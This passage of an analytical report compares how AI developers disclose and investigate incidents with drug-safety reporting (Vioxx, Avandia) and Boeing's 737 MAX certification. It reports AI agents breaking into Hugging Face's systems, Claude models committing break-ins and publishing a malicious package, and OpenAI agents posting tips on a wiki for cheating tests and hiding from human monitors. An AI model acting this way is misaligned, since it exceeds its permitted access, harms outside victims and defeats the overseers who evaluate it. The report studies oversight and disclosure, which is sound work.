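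| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible. |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected. |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate its agents. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and informs Hugging Face. |
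| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible. |
| 23 July | Anthropic begins searching its own test records. |
| 30 July | Anthropic announces three break-ins by Claude models. |

The repeat failure turned out to be a serious setback for OpenAI. Its agents were back on the internet a day after the tests resumed, and by 25 July the company had stopped all training of the research model mainly responsible. But the risk of such a setback could influence only people who foresaw it. The staff who handled the 5 July problem closed the holes they had found, but their leaders missed the wider warning. OpenAI has since acknowledged that some of the early signals could have led to a faster response.

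OpenAI cannot have investigated out of fear that Hugging Face would disclose the attack first, because Hugging Face had already disclosed it. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face wrote that it did not know which model had powered the attack and that it had reported the attack to law enforcement. OpenAI's own alert on 19 July concerned activity inside its network, and at first nobody at OpenAI connected it with Hugging Face. The next day, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and told OpenAI that its own investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server.

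By then OpenAI could hardly have stayed silent for long. It deserves credit for going public within a day, but its announcement is little evidence of what it would do if a victim noticed nothing.

Anthropic stood to gain by not telling, and could probably have kept its break-ins secret for some time, but it told the victims it could reach and the public. This is the best evidence from the summer that a developer will report a failure it could have hidden.

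The timing of the search reflects less well on Anthropic. The earliest of the three break-ins dated from April, about three months before Anthropic looked. The search was quick, so expense does not explain the delay. The simplest explanation is that nobody suspected anything. Anthropic wrote that neither it nor its testing partner had known the test systems were online. OpenAI's announcement gave Anthropic's staff something specific to look for. It also made ignorance harder to defend, because customers and journalists could now ask any developer whether it had checked. In Dye's model, outsiders had raised their estimate of p. The record does not show which effect of the announcement mattered more.

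The prospect of an outside review also helped Anthropic find the fourth break-in. It happened in January, but staff found it only in August, when they were assembling transcripts to share with METR.

### What leaks and trust can do

The wiki takeover is a better test of whether the risk of a leak makes a company speak up. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that independent researchers called the Nightingale collective found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on the site. Many shared tips for cheating in OpenAI's tests and hiding from human monitors. The activity stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI viewed the wiki, which the researchers took as a sign that OpenAI's employees had found the agents and shut them down.

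Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, and did not say when it had learned of the takeover. The public found out through the leak, but the risk of a leak had not persuaded OpenAI to publish first. OpenAI confirmed the incident about four months after the agents started using the site.

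OpenAI said in its defence that it had regarded the takeover as a case of misalignment, similar to others it had already disclosed, and that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such cases. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* accepts part of this. The Hugging Face attack was a security breach with an outside victim, while the wiki posts could have looked to OpenAI like a research finding. The European code of practice that OpenAI has signed sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but the wiki takeover doesn't fit neatly into either category. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki but would not say when. Even if OpenAI's reading was reasonable, the lack of a standard left the company to decide whether to tell the public, and it chose not to.

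Candour earned OpenAI some goodwill in July. Philip Torr, an AI safety expert at Oxford, said in Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* that some companies might not have been as forthcoming as OpenAI and Hugging Face, and Anthropic commended OpenAI, its rival, for publishing. But the goodwill was fragile, and the wiki story revived doubts about how OpenAI had handled the Hugging Face attack. Two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, had already written to the company after that attack to ask whether it knew of similar cases. According to Ryan, it refused to answer.

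Arlen and Kraakman explained why a reputation for honesty is hard to build in this way. Someone who sees a company report an offence cannot tell whether it reports every offence it finds or only some. They were writing about employees judging whether their employer would turn them in, but the public has the same difficulty with AI developers. In *Deviant Machines*, Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) analysed 18 incidents from 2026 and warned that they could not estimate how common such behaviour is, partly because their record depended on what had been disclosed. Until outsiders can count incidents for themselves, they cannot tell a developer that reports all its failures from one that reports half of them, and have little reason to trust the first more.

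## What drug-safety reporting shows about company-held evidence

Drug companies, like AI developers, hold most of the evidence about harm from their own products. But drug companies work under much older reporting rules, and researchers have measured how well companies comply. Lawsuits have forced some of them to hand over internal documents, so outsiders can compare what a company knew with what it published.

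### From the trial to the regulator

A company that wants to sell a drug usually pays for the trials, chooses their design and holds the patient records. It submits the results to a regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Once the drug is on sale, patients and doctors who suspect harm can report it to the FDA or the manufacturer. About 85% of these reports go to the manufacturer, according to *Are Big Drug Companies Too Slow to Report Patient Deaths* (Andrews, 2015).

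The company's staff then decide whether the event was serious, a category that includes deaths, hospital admissions, disabilities and birth defects. They also decide whether it was unexpected, meaning the drug's label does not mention it. If it was both, the company must tell the FDA within 15 calendar days, whether or not it believes the drug was to blame. It investigates and sends its findings later.

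Rules during a trial can be looser on this point. Under the protocol of an Australian trial, *INFERR-Iron infusion in haemodialysis study*, doctors need not report a serious event if they think the study drug had nothing to do with it. If they suspect a link and the event was unexpected, the regulator must be told within 7 days if the event was fatal or life-threatening, and within 15 days otherwise. The doctors' opinion about cause therefore determines whether anyone outside the trial gets an urgent report. The after-sale rule looks like the better model for AI incidents, because developers have the most room to make a judgement that suits them when they decide what caused an incident.

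### Late reports

Paul Ma, Iván Marinovic and Pinar Karaca-Mandic examined more than 1.6 million urgent reports that the FDA received between January 2004 and June 2014. About 10% missed the 15-day deadline, and 40,464 of the 160,383 late reports involved a death, according to Medical Xpress' *Some adverse drug events not reported by manufacturers to FDA* (2015). Companies took more than 90 days to forward almost 6% of the reports that involved a death, compared with 4% of the others.

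The researchers acknowledged that companies might spend longer verifying a death, but the rule gives them no extra time. Marinovic thought the true record was worse. A company can escape the deadline by classifying an event as not serious or by misstating when it learned of the event, and Andrews notes that the FDA has sent warning letters about both. The FDA can also withdraw its approval of a drug if the maker fails to report, and the consumer newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills has urged it to start using that power.

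A newer study of medical devices suggests that companies report their worst news more promptly than the rest. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* covers 4.4 million manufacturers' reports from September 2019 to December 2022, when the deadline for devices was 30 days. Companies sent 71% on time and 13.6% late, and the rest had missing or invalid dates. About 7% of the reports of deaths were late, compared with 13% for injuries and 14% for malfunctions. Three manufacturers accounted for more than half of the late reports, so much of the problem may lie in how a few companies handle their paperwork. Both studies could count only the reports that eventually arrived.

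### Sponsorship bias

Researchers have more evidence on how funding affects the trials themselves. In *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review, Lundh and colleagues examined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with other studies. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. The review found that sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. Their conclusions also matched their results less often.

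On harms, which are closer to the subject of an incident investigation, the review found no clear difference between sponsored and other studies. Only four papers had compared the two, and the estimate was so imprecise that sponsored studies might have been anywhere from a third less likely to almost three times as likely to report favourable results.

Standard measures of trial quality did not explain the gap in efficacy. Sponsored studies assigned patients to groups as soundly as the others did, and more often kept patients and doctors from knowing who was getting which drug. But companies may fund trials of better drugs or test their drugs against weaker rivals, which could also explain the gap.

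Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, compared trials that tested the same psychiatric drugs against each other but had different funders. Wyeth, which made the antidepressant Effexor, was the sole funder of 14 trials comparing Effexor with Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of them, but in only one of the three trials with other funding. Across the sample, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its manufacturer sponsored the trial.

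Most of this effect came from selective publication. Trials that favoured the sponsor's drug were more likely to be published, and the effect shrank when Oostrom added unpublished trials. She found no sign that sponsors had chosen doses, trial lengths or patients to favour their drugs. A developer could produce the same kind of bias by publishing only some of its investigations, even if every report was accurate.

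### Vioxx

Merck began selling the painkiller Vioxx (rofecoxib) in May 1999 and came to earn more than $2.5 billion a year from it. Older painkillers could cause dangerous stomach bleeding, and Merck ran a trial called VIGOR to show that Vioxx was safer. *How Vioxx Exposed Conflicts of Interest at the Food and Drug Administration* (Berman, 2021) recounts that 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis took either Vioxx or an older drug, naproxen. Serious stomach problems were about half as common with Vioxx as with naproxen, but heart attacks were more than four times as common.

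The *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) published the VIGOR results in November 2000. The paper gave the stomach risk of Vioxx relative to naproxen, but for heart attacks it gave the risk of naproxen relative to Vioxx, 0.2. Readers had to invert that figure to see the higher risk with Vioxx. The paper suggested that naproxen had protected patients' hearts. VIGOR had no placebo group, so it could not show whether naproxen was protecting patients or Vioxx was harming them. FDA reviewer Shari Targum pointed out that no placebo-controlled trial of naproxen supported the paper's explanation.

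The paper also left out three heart attacks, all among patients taking Vioxx. Including them raises the Vioxx count from 17 to 20, compared with 4 for naproxen, and the relative risk from 4.25 to 5. The omission had a larger effect on a second conclusion, that the risk differed between patients who should have been taking aspirin for their hearts and those who did not need it. All three heart attacks were in the group that did not need aspirin, and they raise its count from 9 to 12.

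Five years later the journal's editors warned about the paper in *Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005). They cited a memo dated 5 July 2000, which had surfaced in a lawsuit and showed that at least two of the paper's authors had known about the three heart attacks more than four months before publication. The editors also found that somebody had deleted other data on heart problems from the manuscript two days before it was submitted.

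According to CMAJ, a Canadian medical journal, Merck replied that the three heart attacks happened after a cut-off date fixed in advance. Merck had proposed that date itself, a month before the trial ended, and the chairman of the trial's outside safety panel had accepted it.

Merck reported the three heart attacks to the FDA in August 2000, according to a timeline in CMAJ, and the FDA published the full count the following February. The editors of the journal that published the paper saw the new figures in 2001 but assumed that the events had come too late to be included. The drug's label did not change until April 2002, about 20 months after Merck's report to the FDA, so lack of access to the evidence does not fully explain the delay.

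### How Merck counted deaths

Other documents from the lawsuits concerned two trials testing whether Vioxx could slow or prevent Alzheimer's disease. Psaty and Kronmal (2008), in *Reporting Mortality Findings in Trials of Rofecoxib for Alzheimer Disease*, compared an internal Merck analysis from April 2001 with the figures Merck sent to the FDA in July. The Vioxx and placebo groups were almost equal in size.

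| Patients in the trial | Deaths in the internal analysis | Deaths in the report to the FDA |
|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | Vioxx 13, placebo 3 | Vioxx 14, placebo 8 |
| Mild cognitive impairment | Vioxx 21, placebo 9 | Vioxx 15, placebo 9 |
| Both trials | Vioxx 34, placebo 12 | Vioxx 29, placebo 17 |

Merck's statistician had calculated that the death rate with Vioxx was about three times the rate with placebo, using an intention-to-treat analysis, which keeps patients in their original group even after they stop taking the pills. For the report to the FDA, Merck counted deaths in the impairment trial only if they occurred during treatment or within 14 days of its end. That removed six Vioxx deaths and no placebo deaths. For the Alzheimer's trial, Merck extended the count to three months after the trial ended, which added five placebo deaths and one Vioxx death. Both choices narrowed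 the gap, and Merck told the FDA that it saw no specific increase in risk.

Neither way of counting is fraudulent in itself. Psaty and Kronmal accept that counting only deaths during treatment can be better at detecting a danger if the drug harms people only while they take it. But this method misses later deaths if the harm continues after patients stop taking the drug, or if it makes them stop before they die. They preferred to collect the data for both analyses, which would also have let the FDA see how much the results depended on the choice of method.

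In December 2001 the FDA asked whether the impairment trial's safety board knew about the deaths. Merck replied that the trial had no such board and that the differences appeared to be due to chance. The trial ran for about two more years, and 20 more people died in the Vioxx group, compared with 12 in the placebo group. Merck gave the FDA the intention-to-treat data in 2003.

Kronmal saw these files because he was working for a lawyer suing Merck, so he also had a conflict of interest. But the April figures came from Merck's own statistician. A lawyer for Merck called the claims "allegations that have been made and rebutted in the litigation", according to KFF Health News' *Many Vioxx Studies Were Written by Merck Employees, Paid Consultants*.

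In emails from a third trial, a Merck vice president asked a senior scientist to revise his view that Vioxx had probably killed a 73-year-old woman, "so that we don't raise concerns", according to California Healthline's *Merck Officials Reportedly Ignored Conclusion About Death in Vioxx Trial*. Merck later listed the cause of her death as unknown. The company's lawyer called the exchange legitimate scientific debate and said Merck had given the FDA all its trial data.

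Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004. By then more than 80 million people had taken it, according to *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*.

### Avandia

Outsiders also suspected GlaxoSmithKline of playing down the risks of its diabetes drug Avandia (rosiglitazone). In 2007 an analysis of many short trials linked the drug to heart attacks. GlaxoSmithKline's trial, RECORD, had assigned 4,447 people to Avandia or to older diabetes drugs and found no overall increase in deaths and hospital admissions from heart disease. Critics, including FDA reviewers, questioned how the company had run the trial and handled its data. In 2010 Avandia left the European market and the FDA severely restricted its use (NEJM, 2013).

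The FDA also made GlaxoSmithKline pay for an independent review of the trial's records. *Results of a reevaluation of cardiovascular outcomes in the RECORD trial* (Mahaffey, Hafley and colleagues, 2013) describes how a team at the Duke Clinical Research Institute carried it out. A computer program searched the original data for possible heart attacks and strokes. Staff read the case files for any it had missed and removed information about which drug each patient had taken. Two doctors then judged each case separately, and a larger group settled any disagreement.

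The Duke team got a hazard ratio of 0.95 for the combined risk of a heart attack, a stroke or a death from heart disease or an unknown cause. A ratio of 1 would mean that Avandia and the older drugs were equally risky. The original investigators got 0.93. For heart attacks alone, the Duke team got 1.13 and the original investigators got 1.14.

The two groups gave the same cause for 79% of the 251 deaths that both had judged. Duke's doctors were more willing to call a cause unknown when the records were thin, and they counted 184 deaths from heart disease or unknown causes, compared with the original group's 131. But the extra deaths were split almost equally between the two arms of the trial, so the comparison hardly changed. Experienced doctors working from written definitions disagreed on about a fifth of the deaths, so a disagreement over the cause of an AI incident is not proof of bias.

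An FDA panel discussed the review in June 2013. Thirteen members voted to modify the restrictions on Avandia, seven to remove them, five to keep them and one to withdraw the drug, according to Healio (2013), a medical news site. The FDA lifted the special restrictions that year.

GlaxoSmithKline paid $3 billion to settle charges over several drugs, including a charge that it had withheld safety data about Avandia. But the records of its trial still supported the result it published, so people who had inferred from the company's motives that the result was wrong would have been mistaken.

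The review could not correct the trial's flaws. Patients and doctors in RECORD knew who was taking Avandia, which might have affected which problems they reported. Duke sent 70 queries about suspected heart attacks and strokes, and only 19 produced more data, according to a summary of its methods posted by Stanford Health Care. The reviewing doctors thought 35% of the events had too little information for a confident judgement, and Mahaffey and colleagues could not rule out that Avandia raised the risk of a heart attack by about 60%. The review largely settled whether GlaxoSmithKline had misjudged its records, but not whether Avandia causes heart attacks.

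In both cases, the raw records let outsiders test what the company had published. They undermined the published account of Vioxx but supported that of Avandia. The FDA ordered the Avandia review, while much of the Vioxx evidence emerged only because patients sued.

### Safeguards

Trial registration limits a sponsor's power to bury results. The company lists a trial publicly before it begins, so outsiders know it exists even if nobody publishes the outcome. Leading medical journals made this a condition of publication from 2005, and a US law that took effect in 2007 required companies to submit results to a public database. Oostrom found that the sponsorship effect was smaller after the journals' rule and among registered trials, although other research practices were changing at the same time. A similar register for AI incidents would record each investigation when it opened, so outsiders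 could ask about any that never produced a report.

A data monitoring committee protects patients while a trial is running. Its members, who should have no stake in the drug, can see which group is doing worse and recommend stopping. Such a committee helped end the sale of Vioxx, which Merck withdrew after the committee for a colon polyp prevention trial recommended stopping the trial because of heart problems (Nissen 2006, *ADAPT*).

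The FDA had not required a committee for the Alzheimer's trials. According to Terrell Hogan's *Maker of Vioxx Is Accused of Deception*, a news report reposted by a law firm, Merck said it had relied on in-house monitoring because many elderly people were already taking Vioxx, apparently safely. Psaty and Kronmal believe a committee would have stopped the impairment trial early.

Committee members can also have conflicts of interest. Soon after the chairman of the VIGOR panel accepted Merck's cut-off date, he signed a contract to advise the company for 12 days at $5,000 a day. The contract doesn't show that the money affected his decision, but a rule against such contracts would have kept the question from arising.

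Blinded judging addresses the bias that comes from wanting a particular answer. Doctors who do not know which drug a patient took decide whether the patient had a heart attack, so they cannot favour the sponsor, even unconsciously. An AI developer could similarly ask reviewers to classify a model's actions without telling them which model or version produced the transcript. Hiding who built the model would be harder, since its writing style might reveal the developer.

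The last safeguard is the regulator's power to demand data and inspect the people who collected it. FDA reviewers could challenge the naproxen theory and count all 20 heart attacks because they had more data than the published paper reported. Inspection was weaker in practice. Psaty and Kronmal wrote in 2008 that the FDA inspected few trials, usually after the fact, and relied on companies to correct serious violations voluntarily.

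### How far the comparison holds

Heart attacks are common, so no doctor could tell from a single patient's heart attack that Vioxx had caused it. Voluntary reports are poor at detecting such harms, and may miss more than 90% of serious drug reactions. The danger became clear only when researchers counted heart attacks among thousands of people and compared the rate with that of a control group. Outsiders could easily check this evidence by recounting the cases and repeating the calculation.

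Many AI incidents are single events. When Claude published a malicious package, the transcript recorded the action, so nobody needed a control group to establish that Claude had done it. The cause remained uncertain. Recounting incidents cannot identify the cause, and there may be only one case to study.

AI developers can put a model back in the same situation hundreds of times and change one detail at a time, which drug companies can't do with a patient. Re-runs make the investigation of a single event more like a trial, because investigators can measure how often the bad behaviour occurs and compare the rate across models. But the developer then faces the same kinds of choices that Merck did. It has to decide where in the transcript to start, how many runs to make and which actions to count as a repeat, and it can make those decisions after seeing early results. Writing them down in advance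 would help for the same reason that trial registration does.

Drug researchers also have agreed definitions of medical events. The Duke doctors applied the original trial's written criteria for a heart attack, then a newer set from the FDA, and got similar results from both. AI developers have not agreed on what counts as an incident, as OpenAI showed when it defended its silence about the German wiki. Until they agree, their incident counts will be of little use for comparing companies.

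Evidence about drugs is also held by more parties. A patient's hospital keeps its own records, and a doctor who suspects harm can go directly to the FDA. The nearest equivalent in an AI incident is the victim's server logs, which helped Hugging Face connect its intruder to OpenAI. But a victim may notice nothing, like the two that Anthropic reached, and server logs do not contain what the model wrote before it acted. If the developer loses that transcript, there may be no other copy.

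## Boeing's delegated certification and the 737 MAX

Under delegated certification, some employees of American aircraft manufacturers act for the regulator. Boeing engineers approved much of the 737 MAX this way, and the airliner later crashed twice within five months, killing 346 people. Public bodies investigated the crashes, although critics of AI developers often cite Boeing as a warning about self-investigation.

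The fullest account is the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which draws on about 600,000 pages of records, two dozen interviews and many whistleblowers. Democratic staff wrote it, and the committee's Republicans called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. Its harshest judgements therefore deserve some caution. But many of its facts come from Boeing emails, and it quotes similar findings by a panel of American and foreign aviation experts in the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019).

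### How Boeing's employees came to act for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify every American-made aircraft before anyone can sell it. It has too few staff to check each part itself, so for more than 50 years it has authorised people in the industry to do some of the checking. Regulators in other countries do the same, since a manufacturer's engineers know its product best. The FAA is supposed to delegate familiar, low-risk work and check anything new or critical to safety itself.

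Under the older system, the FAA appointed individual engineers, who dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. In 2005 it created a programme that authorises a whole company, which can then choose the engineers. Boeing appointed about 1,500 of these authorised representatives, paid their salaries and supervised them. They communicated with the FAA's specialists through Boeing's managers and advisers, partly to limit the number of questions the specialists received. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that this made it harder to communicate concerns freely.

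The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had between 42 and 45 employees, according to different counts. By the panel's count, only 24 were engineers, and six of those were senior. As work on the MAX progressed, the FAA delegated more of it to Boeing. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the project's 87 certification tasks, and by November 2016, four months before it certified the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91.

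Authorised representatives were supposed to put the FAA's interests first, but Boeing controlled their pay and prospects. In Boeing's 2016 survey, 39% of the representatives who responded perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. A whistleblower gave the results to the House Transportation Committee. The committee describes the 39% in one place as having perceived potential pressure and in another as having experienced it, so the figure doesn't show how many people changed a decision. Two senior MAX programme managers told the committee's staff that they knew of the survey, but they dismissed undue pressure as a significant issue.

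The FAA had already recognised the conflict of interest among the leaders of Boeing's authorised unit. In a settlement that took effect in January 2016, it barred the unit's two most senior officials from advocating for the company.

### The software and its single sensor

The MAX updated an airliner that the FAA first certified in 1967. Its engines were larger than the previous model's and sat in a different position, which made the aircraft handle poorly as it approached a stall, the point at which the wings lose lift. To fix this, Boeing first considered small metal vanes on the wings, then turned to software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). A sensor near the nose measured the angle at which the aircraft met the oncoming air. If the angle was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, a surface at the tail, to push the nose down.

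MCAS originally worked only at high speed, in conditions airline passengers would rarely experience, and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found problems near stalls at lower speeds, Boeing let MCAS act at those speeds too and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. Boeing did not then repeat its analysis of what would happen if parts of the system failed.

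The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. Birds and airport equipment can damage the sensors, and CNN found at least 216 reports since 2004 of sensors that had failed or needed repair, replacement or adjustment. Boeing had already built a safer version of MCAS for a US Air Force refuelling tanker. That version used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and switched off when a pilot pulled back on the controls.

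Boeing accepted a single sensor on the MAX because it had not rated an unwanted activation as dangerous enough to require a backup. It based that rating on the assumption that pilots would recognise the problem as a runaway stabiliser, a fault they already knew, and start to correct it within about four seconds, in line with FAA guidance. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies supporting that guidance. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes in the United States, found that Boeing had not tested how pilots would cope with all the alarms that a failed sensor could set off at once.

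### What Boeing's staff noticed

Boeing's files contained several warnings about these choices.

| Date | What staff noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | In a simulator, a test pilot took more than 10 seconds to react to an unwanted activation and judged the result "catastrophic". | At least four authorised representatives came to know of the result. The committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA. |
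| December 2015 | An authorised representative asked whether one failed sensor could cause trouble for MCAS. | Boeing kept the single-sensor design. |
| June 2016 | After a test flight in which MCAS worked against the pilot, engineers asked about faulty readings and repeated activations. | A colleague wrote, wrongly, that faulty readings would shut MCAS down. A review meeting saw no need for a redesign. |
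| August 2017 | Boeing found that an alert for disagreement between the two sensors did not work on most MAX aircraft. | An authorised representative agreed to delay the repair until 2020. Boeing told airlines and the FAA only after the first crash. |

These warnings stand out partly because the committee knew how the aircraft had crashed. Engineers on a large project raise many concerns, and most turn out not to matter. Boeing told the committee that its experts and pilots had considered repeated activation and judged that crews could handle it with familiar techniques. In the 2012 simulator tests, another pilot had reacted in about four seconds with a colleague's help.

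However, in internal documents Boeing called the four-second reaction "typical" and treated the other as a slow case. The company could have tested more pilots to find out how common slow reactions were, but it accepted thin evidence for the result that suited the design. People with a stake in a conclusion tend to do the same in the experiments on self-serving bias. The chief project engineer later told the committee's staff that he had approved the stronger version of MCAS without knowing about the 10-second test, the single sensor or the possibility of repeated activation. He said he had relied on the programme's engineers.

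Boeing also had a financial reason to avoid closer scrutiny. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required pilots of the previous model to train in a simulator before flying the MAX. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more. In 2013, Boeing staff worried that emphasising that MCAS was a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact". They decided to describe it to outsiders as an addition to the existing Speed Trim system, and an authorised representative agreed.

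### What the FAA knew

Boeing denies that it hid MCAS. It told the committee that its employees had repeatedly mentioned the system by name to the FAA and described it as new, that it had disclosed the wider operating range, and that FAA staff had watched the stronger version in flight tests. The committee accepted that the FAA had received some of this information. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the information had reached the FAA in fragments and gone to disconnected groups. Boeing had also failed to update some certification documents after the redesign.

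One exchange shows how this could happen without anyone lying. On 30 March 2016, a few hours after Boeing's managers approved the stronger MCAS, a Boeing pilot asked an FAA official for permission to remove the system from the flight manual. The official agreed without knowing about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether the pilot knew about it.

The FAA gave up its best opportunities to look more closely. In 2015 it had kept approval of a safety analysis that covered MCAS, but it delegated that approval to Boeing's unit in December 2016. The next month it rejected another relevant analysis because some information needed correcting, and at the same time delegated final approval of that analysis. It certified the MAX on 8 March 2017.

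None of this necessarily broke the rules. The DOT Office of Inspector General found in a February 2021 audit, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. It also found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. Boeing had no specific duty to share the 10-second result, and the House committee used that example to argue for such a duty.

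### Between the crashes

On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor on a MAX operated by Indonesia's Lion Air triggered MCAS. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit told the crew how to cut power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. The captain reported several warnings but did not mention this step in the maintenance log. The next day, a different crew took off in the same aircraft. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard.

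Eight days later, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin warning that a false sensor reading could push the nose down without the pilots' command. The warning was accurate, but it did not mention that the movement came from MCAS, software missing from the pilots' manuals. The FAA's emergency directive the next day also omitted MCAS, although FAA staff had included it in a draft. Boeing described MCAS to airlines on 10 November, after some of them asked about it, but did not tell the public.

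In December, FAA analysts estimated that if MCAS was left as it was, there could be 15 more fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths over the lifetime of the MAX fleet. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The estimate assumed that nobody would fix MCAS, so officials could have believed that a repair within months would prevent most of those crashes. But passengers' safety depended on the repair arriving before another sensor failed. A year later, the FAA's head of aviation safety told the committee's staff that he was not familiar with the details of the estimate.

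The same month, Boeing told the FAA that it had not repeated its failure analyses after strengthening MCAS, and acknowledged that it had not tested in a simulator how combined failures leading to an unwanted activation would affect pilots. FAA staff reviewed the certification and, in a draft dated 8 February 2019, identified gaps in what Boeing had provided but no breach of the regulations, a finding that did not settle whether the aircraft was safe to fly.

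In a letter to the FAA on 30 January, Boeing maintained that its reason for removing MCAS from pilots' training material was still valid, and recommended the lowest level of training on the system, which would only have required pilots to read about it. The letter came from the deputy head of Boeing's authorised unit, which was supposed to represent the FAA inside the company. On 1 March the FAA warned that the planned changes to MCAS might not qualify for that level of training.

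Nine days later, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people aboard. A false sensor reading had again set off MCAS. The FAA grounded the aircraft on 13 March, after authorities in China, the European Union and Canada had acted. The agency had repeatedly said between the crashes that it lacked the data to justify grounding the MAX.

These months resemble an AI developer's self-investigation more closely than the certification does. Boeing had to explain a failure of its own product while still selling it, and each admission about MCAS would have made it harder to defend the training policy its sales depended on. But the FAA shares the blame for the decision to keep the aircraft flying. It had its own estimate of the danger and the power to ground the aircraft, and Boeing's employees could not have made that decision for it.

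### Public investigators

Government investigators, not Boeing, issued the official findings on what caused each crash. Indonesia's transport safety committee led the first investigation and Ethiopia's accident investigation bureau led the second. The NTSB contributed a study of the plane's certification to the Indonesian report and published its own safety recommendations in September 2019.

The Indonesian investigators could reject evidence from parties with something to lose. A Lion Air mechanic supplied photographs that supposedly documented the sensor's installation, but the investigators found that the photographs were of another aircraft. They also disagreed with Boeing's reasons for leaving MCAS out of the manuals. They wrote that a crew unaware of MCAS might mistake it for Speed Trim, which moves the stabiliser more slowly.

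Indonesia's independent investigators published their final report in October 2019, a year after the first crash and more than seven months after the second. In the meantime, the FAA had to decide whether the MAX should fly, and it depended on Boeing for much of the information. Even when an independent inquiry is good, the company's preliminary account may determine what everybody else does until the inquiry is finished.

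### Reforms and the case for delegation

After the crashes, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. In 2021, Peter DeFazio, chair of the House Transportation Committee, urged the FAA to implement it "without delay" and said the agency had much left to correct. The FAA had begun to address undue pressure on Boeing's representatives, but in a 2021 audit the DOT Office of Inspector General was not convinced that the agency's oversight could identify future high-risk problems. According to Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021), the FAA still lacked thorough oversight of the employees who approved Boeing's designs and was struggling with limited engineering resources. The Office of Inspector General made 14 recommendations, and the FAA accepted all of them.

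Boeing redesigned MCAS to use both sensors. The FAA's August 2020 preliminary summary of its review of the aircraft listed reliance on a single sensor as the first safety issue and repeated MCAS commands as the second. Boeing engineers had raised both issues before certification.

Staff of the Republican-chaired Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests during the recertification that followed the grounding. The tests measured how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure, and Boeing's earlier assumption about that reaction time had proved wrong.

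Defenders of delegation can point out that the FAA could not have done all this work itself. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft. Most delegated approvals evidently did not lead to disaster, since US airlines had only one passenger death from 2010 to 2018, over roughly 90 million flights. But that record also reflects the work of pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers, and it includes aircraft that the FAA certified before the current programme began. Two Boeing models developed under the programme, the 787 and the MAX, had to stop flying because of safety problems, although the House committee did not attribute all of those problems to delegation.

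The history of MCAS also partly supports the argument from expertise, because Boeing's employees noticed the dangers before anyone outside did. But they had no direct way to reach someone who could insist on a redesign. Moving decisions to the FAA might not have been enough, since its managers had sometimes overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour, including over lightning protection on the 787. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that the FAA be more directly involved in safety-critical work and ensure that Boeing's representatives could speak to the FAA's engineers without fear of punishment.

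### What carries over to AI

AI has no equivalent of the FAA's certifying authority, so a developer's employees act only for the company when they approve a model or investigate an incident. Boeing's representatives also had a formal duty to the FAA, which had delegated the work to them and could take it back, reject a safety analysis or ground the aircraft. An AI developer usually needs no one else's agreement to decide that its model is safe to run again. In this respect, the comparison with Boeing makes AI developers look more constrained than they are.

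The way warnings got lost at Boeing applies better to AI developers. Boeing's chief project engineer did not know what his colleagues had learned, much as OpenAI's leaders missed the significance of the message board that one of their teams had seen. Investigators who ask only what the decision-makers knew could find that everyone acted reasonably and miss the failure to pass information on.

AI developers' reliance on human monitors resembles Boeing's assumption about pilots. A developer may treat a risky test as acceptable because staff can stop it when an alarm sounds. In June, OpenAI's on-call staff saw no need to stop a test after such an alarm. Before relying on staff as a safeguard, developers could measure how often and how quickly those staff recognise a real problem among many alerts.

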